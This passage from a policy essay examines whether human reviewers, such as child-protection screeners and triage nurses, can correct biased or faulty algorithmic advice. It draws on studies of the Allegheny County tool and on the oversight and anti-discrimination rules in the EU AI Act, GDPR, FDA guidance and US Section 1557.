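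*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four prospective studies in real clinics, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. None of the four compared accuracy between social groups, although data on the patients' backgrounds were available.

### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

Child protection offers better field evidence that people can depart from advice when it is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records, for the risk that a child will be placed in foster care or reported again. If the predicted risk of foster care is very high, the tool labels the case "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's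 approval not to investigate.

For some time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, such as zeros for families that did have a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen.

When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score was too low, but only about 30% otherwise. The investigation rate for cases that should have been mandatory was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Workers overruled 34% of all the "mandatory" labels they saw, but 43% of those that appeared by mistake.

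Later decisions suggest that the workers were right. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 was too low and workers investigated, the county then provided services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% of other cases in that range.

This pattern doesn't show that the workers noticed when a score was wrong, because someone who read the family's real history and never looked at the score would have produced much the same one. But the workers did respond to the tool, since the investigation rate for cases that qualified as mandatory rose from 58% to 71% after its introduction. They seem to have combined the score with what they knew from other sources, which is what a hospital hopes its nurses will do.

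However, the correction was lopsided. The top range of scores was the only one where workers were clearly less likely to investigate when a score was too high. The fault also wasn't a bias against any group, so catching it doesn't show that workers would catch discriminatory advice.

### Whether they reduced racial disparity

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions in the same county with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a high score.

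| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The share of the added disparity carried through is (7.1 − 7.8) / (17.9 − 7.8), or about −7%. By this measure, the workers kept out all of the disparity the tool would have added, but they did little to reduce the gap that existed before it. This fits De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that the tool neither significantly narrowed nor widened the racial disparities in the county's decisions.

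Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children overall, which can widen a gap by itself. Under a stricter rule of investigating only "mandatory" cases, the county would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' overall rate was between the rates under these two rules, but their gap was smaller than under either, so investigating fewer children than the tool advised probably explains only part of the improvement.

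A more serious limitation is that these gaps compare all children in hotline reports, not children in equal danger. If Black children in these reports were at greater risk on average, even a fair system would investigate them more often. The figures therefore show that the workers moderated the score's effect, but not how much of what they removed was bias.

Stapleton and colleagues did the study because the county supplied corrected data after they had published a first analysis, in which some children had more than one identity number. The new data also came with different rules for which cases to exclude. The tool alone was more accurate than workers with the tool in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). The finding on racial disparity held in both analyses, but Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the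 workers or the tool were more accurate. A hospital that keeps a log should therefore settle how it identifies patients and which visits it excludes before it calculates anything.

The two studies cover the same county in overlapping years, so they don't confirm each other independently. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 referrals at another child-protection agency. For randomly chosen families, the team deciding whether to investigate could look at a similar score. Teams didn't have to look at it, but they did in at least 73% of these decisions.

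Where teams had the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change. Teams with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at a rate close to that for other low-scoring children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income halved, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, in both effectiveness and fairness. That comparison is less certain, because no group of families had decisions based on the score alone.

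This trial also shows that a hospital could measure an unaided baseline in live use, even when a wrong decision may endanger a child.

### Patients the reviewer never sees

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems have used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. Because unequal access to care reduces spending on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

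Doctors had a say in enrollment for only some patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the system automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrollment, depending on their doctor's input. A doctor's judgment could therefore help a sick Black patient whose score was too low if she was still in that middle range, but the system did not flag her if she was below it.

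Grimon and Mills cite this study as one in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's bias. Even attentive doctors would have had difficulty correcting it completely under this arrangement. The same could happen in triage if nurses review only the cases that software marks as uncertain. The department's log should therefore include the patients whom nobody reviewed. Otherwise the review could look excellent even if most undertriage occurs among those patients.

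### What the screeners had

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the Allegheny workers did well, but they suggest several reasons. The most important may be that the fault corrupted only the score. The workers still knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which had the family's correct history. A triage nurse has an advantage over them because she can see and examine the patient. But if a family can't describe a child's pain in English, the nurse and the AI both work from a poor history, and she has no correct version to look up.

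The workers had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after a tool arrives will do as well. A hospital can check this in its log by comparing nurses who triaged patients before the software came with nurses who have always worked with it. Differences in general experience would complicate this, so the fairest comparison is between nurses who have similar years in the job but work in departments that adopted the software at different times.

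Having time and colleagues may also have helped. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, about five people discussed each family, usually on the next weekday morning, with one looking up records while another took notes. They still had only minutes for each decision, but colleagues could question them, and the tool improved fairness more in larger teams. A triage nurse often works alone and, according to Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, has three to five minutes. One of the 18 Shanghai nurses they interviewed said of the AI that "we do not know what its judgment logic is".

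The Allegheny tool gave no explanations either. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the original records.

The tool's prediction also differed from the decision the workers had to make. It predicted events such as removal from the home over the following months or years, while they had to decide whether a child needed an investigation now. They had to think for themselves to get from the score to a decision. Triage software often recommends the exact level that the nurse has to enter, so she can accept it without that step. This may be one reason why flags seemed to pass on less bias than recommendations in the hotline experiment.

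Finally, the Allegheny workers kept the racial gap smaller than the high-score rule would have by investigating fewer children. They investigated 50.2% of Black children rather than the rule's 67.9%, which saved the county work. A nurse has to do more work to correct undertriage, and on a crowded night she has to find the patient a bed. A full department makes that correction harder, whereas a shortage of investigators would have pushed the Allegheny workers towards the smaller gap. The cases with faulty scores are a closer parallel to undertriage, because there the workers mainly made up for scores that were too low, which meant investigating more.

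### Whether review is only symbolic

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, that human review of medical AI is more often symbolic reassurance than real protection. They give three reasons: AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, a single reviewer tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the advice. They add that constant human oversight is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, and may even increase the risk there.

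The Allegheny record is good evidence that review need not be symbolic. Workers there went against the score in hundreds of ordinary decisions, and more often when the score was wrong. But the record is weaker evidence against the viewpoint's third reason, because these workers had intact records, experience working without the tool and real freedom to disagree. Where nurses lack these, Abulibdeh and colleagues may well be right. Their article presents an argument without new measurements, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether their description fits its own department.

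The second reason is harder to answer with the child-protection studies. Stapleton and colleagues compared Black children with White children, which could miss a problem confined to, say, Black girls with disabilities. A hospital's log can cover such combinations, but few patients may fall into each one. If 10% of urgent patients are Black and 10% of those need an interpreter, only one urgent patient in 100 is a Black patient who needs an interpreter. For groups this small, the hospital may learn more by reading every undertriaged case than by calculating a rate.

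Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI advice as one contribution to a discussion, that institutions take on more of the liability, and that bodies run by the affected communities get the power to suspend harmful systems. The last proposal addresses the risk that a hospital keeps a log for years without acting on it. For example, a department could decide in advance to switch off the advice for chest pain if the gap between women and men stays above 5 points for two consecutive quarters. It would also have to name the person or body who can give that order, even when the department is busy and the software is saving time.

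## What the law expects of the reviewer

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, a hospital that has reason to think its triage software endangers patients' health or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. But most of the Act's rules on human oversight concern the person who uses the software day to day.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, point 5(d), puts emergency patient triage systems in this class, along with systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching help. According to a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include software that prioritizes patients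 in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment, and exclude appointment tools and software that transcribes emergency calls. Adding a clinician to review the output doesn't change the classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

The Act divides this duty between the developer and the hospital. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The table compares these duties with the four conditions that a reviewer must meet to correct biased advice.

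| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the advice is wrong | The developer must enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias | Awareness doesn't tell a nurse which advice is wrong |
| Have independent grounds | The developer must enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly, and the hospital must choose competent people | Nurses need not form their own judgment before they see the advice |
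| Have time and authority | Reviewers must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and must have authority and "necessary support" | There is no minimum time per patient |
| Correct the right cases in the right direction | The developer must examine its data for bias and try to reduce it | No provision expressly requires anyone to compare corrections between groups |

The Act is strongest on authority. A hospital that requires the charge nurse's approval for every override would have trouble showing that its other nurses have the authority to override. The Act is weaker on time because it doesn't explicitly require enough staff, though a regulator could decide that "necessary support" includes this. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Triage has no such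 rule, so the hospital decides whether a second nurse reviews the case.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention selective adherence, in which a reviewer follows advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, although this bias may matter more for fairness between groups.

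Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. The developer has to enable awareness of automation bias, but psychologists have found that its causes include the reviewer's motivation and the organization she works in. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't hire another nurse for the night shift or stop a manager from rewarding fast decisions. Warnings alone also had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

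The duty to train staff is now weaker. The Act used to require developers and hospitals to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires them only to "take measures to support" this knowledge, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. This duty already applies, unlike the high-risk duties.

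### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply to triage systems from August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for triage systems and the other systems listed in Annex III. For AI in medical devices and other products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is now August 2, 2028.

Many triage tools will belong to both categories. Software that gives clinical guidance about an individual patient is likely to be a medical device. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer interviewed in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), explains that a device becomes high-risk under the Act if an independent assessor has to approve it. The amendment sets no separate date for tools in both categories, but it requires their developers to use the assessment procedure for devices. That might seem to point to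 the later date, and Lölfing describes August 2028 as the final deadline for medical devices in general.

However, the earlier date seems the better reading for triage. The amendment applies the December 2027 date to every system that is high-risk because of Annex III, with no exception for devices. Osborne Clarke reports that under the Commission's draft, the two routes to high-risk status apply in parallel, so a tool can still fall under Annex III if it is a device. The draft isn't binding and the question isn't settled, but a hospital that plans for December 2, 2027, is safe on either reading.

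In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main rulebook for AI in medical devices. The July amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. If the proposal passes, lawyers will have to work out what it means for a device that is also listed in Annex III.

Software that is already in use may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the duties apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as placed on the market when the developer first sells that type and model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and the exemption would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, but a private hospital could use an old triage tool indefinitely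 without these oversight duties.

This could also discourage developers from fixing biased models. If retraining a model to remove a bias counts as a significant design change, the developer would have to bring the whole system into line with the Act. Some developers might leave the bias in place, and the hospital would have to rely on its nurses to correct it.

### Proving that a reviewer relied too much on the advice

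Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Proving that a reviewer relied too much on the advice requires knowing what she should have decided without the bias, which is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions.

Suppose a nurse first rates a man with stomach pain level 3, then sees the AI's level 4 and changes her rating to match. He waits three hours and goes home well. She may have given in to the software or sensibly accepted a second opinion. His recovery doesn't settle which, because a patient can recover after an unreasonable delay. A second experienced nurse could say that level 3 was right, and a third might disagree.

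When the advice is biased, an authority would also need a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. If a hospital's nurses undertriage 9% of urgent patients in one group and 3% in another, the hospital can't look up whether that difference violates the Act.

The argument is strongest for single decisions. With many patients, an authority could compare decisions made with and without the advice, or have experienced nurses re-rate a random sample (see the section on live use). This could show that the advice widened a gap between groups, even if nobody could say which individual decisions were wrong. It still wouldn't show why the nurses followed the advice, which matters because the Act's wording is about their tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical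 standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give authorities something to measure a design against.

Hospitals in the EU need patients' ethnicity or health data for such comparisons, and data protection law restricts the use of both. A new Article 4a lets hospitals process these data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data, such as anonymized data, would do. The article doesn't require hospitals to compare groups or otherwise look for bias.

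The law's conditions on using sensitive data also limit how a hospital can check its human review. Other parties are not allowed to receive or access the data, so small departments that need to pool their results may have to share totals for each group instead of patients' records. The hospital must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so if a software update brings the bias back, it may no longer have the old records for comparison.

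### When the nurse's decision counts as the software's

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A hospital might assume that this can't apply to triage because a nurse makes the final decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU weakened that assumption in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that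 producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would lose the protection of Article 22 whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

If a nurse accepts 98 of every 100 triage levels that the AI advises, a patient could argue that she draws strongly on the advice, so the software has effectively decided how long he waits. The effect seems significant enough, since European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions list decisions that affect access to health services as an example of significant ones.

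The hospital could reply that its situation differs from *SCHUFA*, where one organization produced the score and another used it, and the Court worried that this split would leave people without legal protection. A hospital usually controls both the software's use and the nurse's decision, so that gap in protection may not exist. The hospital could also argue that a nurse can agree with the software without relying on it. If she rates each patient before she sees the advice, she might agree with good software 98% of the time without using it.

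The second reply depends on evidence. If nurses record their first judgments, the hospital can show how often they reached the AI's level independently. If nurses see the AI's level first and accept it in two seconds, the hospital has little to support its argument. The same guidelines on automated decisions require more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements match the second and third conditions, independent grounds and authority, fairly closely.

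If Article 22 applied, the hospital would need an exception, such as a law that authorizes the practice with suitable safeguards. Because triage uses health data, the hospital would generally also need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits this use for reasons of substantial public interest. Consent is a poor option for a patient arriving with chest pain. In some cases, the patient would also gain a right to human intervention, even though the hospital believed its existing review already provided it.

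However, a hospital can satisfy Article 22 and still treat patients unfairly. A nurse who overrides the AI for 30% of patients, nearly all of whom speak her language, is plainly making her own decisions, even though she treats other patients unfairly. Article 22 concerns whether a person decides, so it doesn't cover the fourth condition, that the reviewer corrects the right cases.

### The American test of independent review

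In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
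3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

The EU's AI Act makes a clinician's review an extra duty for high-risk systems, while under the American test the possibility of such a review can help a developer avoid device regulation.

Triage software may have trouble passing the test because triage leaves so little time. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption. The 2022 version explained that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice when they must act urgently, since they don't have time to consider other information. It also warned that people are more likely to rely on a single specific output than on a list of options. In January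 2026, the FDA made the guidance more lenient about software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it kept its concern about time-critical decisions.

Software that recommends a triage level for a patient who may need treatment within minutes is therefore probably a device, though this depends on what the developer intends it for. A device can still be sold, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

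The American rule addresses the second condition directly and gives more weight to time than the AI Act's text does. But it covers what the software lets clinicians do, not what they actually do. A developer could explain every input clearly enough to satisfy the fourth criterion, and a nurse could still click "accept" without reading the explanation. Physicians in Laxar and colleagues' experiment relied on survival estimates about equally with and without an explanation. The rule also does not require comparing groups of patients.

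### The American duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both AI systems and paper flowcharts, so it would include triage software and the Emergency Severity Index.

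Under the regulation, a hospital must not discriminate on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. These last two duties have applied since May 2025.

Whether a hospital's effort is reasonable depends partly on its size and resources, on what the developer has told it about possible discrimination, and on whether it has a process for evaluating its tools. Human review might form part of a reasonable effort, but under the rule, having a reviewer isn't proof that the risk is gone. If a hospital knows from its own log that nurses correct 60% of the AI's errors for one group and 40% for another, that review would be hard to call an adequate remedy.

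The duty to search for risky tools has a gap because it depends on whether a tool's inputs measure traits such as race, age or sex. The triage software in the three American departments described earlier uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to consider the risk of discrimination on those grounds, but it doesn't use race or language. Jarrett and colleagues found that the detail "frequent visitor to the emergency department" could turn a model away from the sicker patient, but this phrase doesn't measure race either. If such phrases appear more often in one racial group's notes, the general ban may still apply, but the hospital might not find the problem through the required search.

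The six-year-old whose family needs an interpreter has somewhat better protection. American civil rights law generally treats discrimination against people with limited English as national-origin discrimination. The 2024 regulation also has an unusually specific review rule for a related case, requiring a qualified human translator to check any critical text that a hospital translates by machine. That reviewer has independent grounds for judging the translation almost by definition, since she can read both languages.

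The regulation's future is less certain than the ban's. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left in place the duties concerning race, national origin, age and disability. The department can revise or withdraw the regulation, but only Congress can repeal Section 1557.

### Who answers for a biased decision

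All these rules leave open who should take the blame when the review fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most people can't do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools seem safe to adopt and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and companies that choose and build the tools to the front-line staff who use them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

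This can be unfair, because even a nurse who usually meets each of the four conditions will miss much of the wrong advice. If the hospital holds her responsible for everything she missed, it blames her for errors no one at the desk could have seen and for errors she had no time to look for. The developer and the managers who set the staffing had more influence over many of those errors than she did.

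The reply is that patients need a person who can answer for what happened to them. If the woman with chest pressure waits for two hours, she can reasonably ask why, and "the software is right 90% of the time" doesn't explain her wait. A named nurse with real power to override the advice can explain what she saw and why she agreed with it. Being responsible for the decision also gives the nurse a reason to look carefully. Removing the nurse wouldn't automatically make the developer answerable, and it might leave the patient with only a complaints form.

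The AI Act alone does little for this patient. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that the EU's AI rules use the language of rights but serve mainly to manage risk. The oversight articles fit that description because they impose duties on developers and hospitals but don't give the patient a right to an effective reviewer. Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and triage could qualify. The hospital, not the individual nurse, must provide that explanation.

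The two sides disagree mainly about how often a nurse has the time, information and authority to oversee the AI's advice. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and the public could then review that case. He was writing about government, but a hospital could do the same by testing its nurses with deliberately biased advice before buying the software.

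That would also make it easier to divide responsibility sensibly. The nurse can answer for whether she examined the woman and used her authority, and her managers for the eleven people waiting and the approval she needed for an override. But no nurse can answer for a gap of five percentage points that takes hundreds of urgent patients to detect, so the hospital also has to name someone who sees those figures and must explain them.
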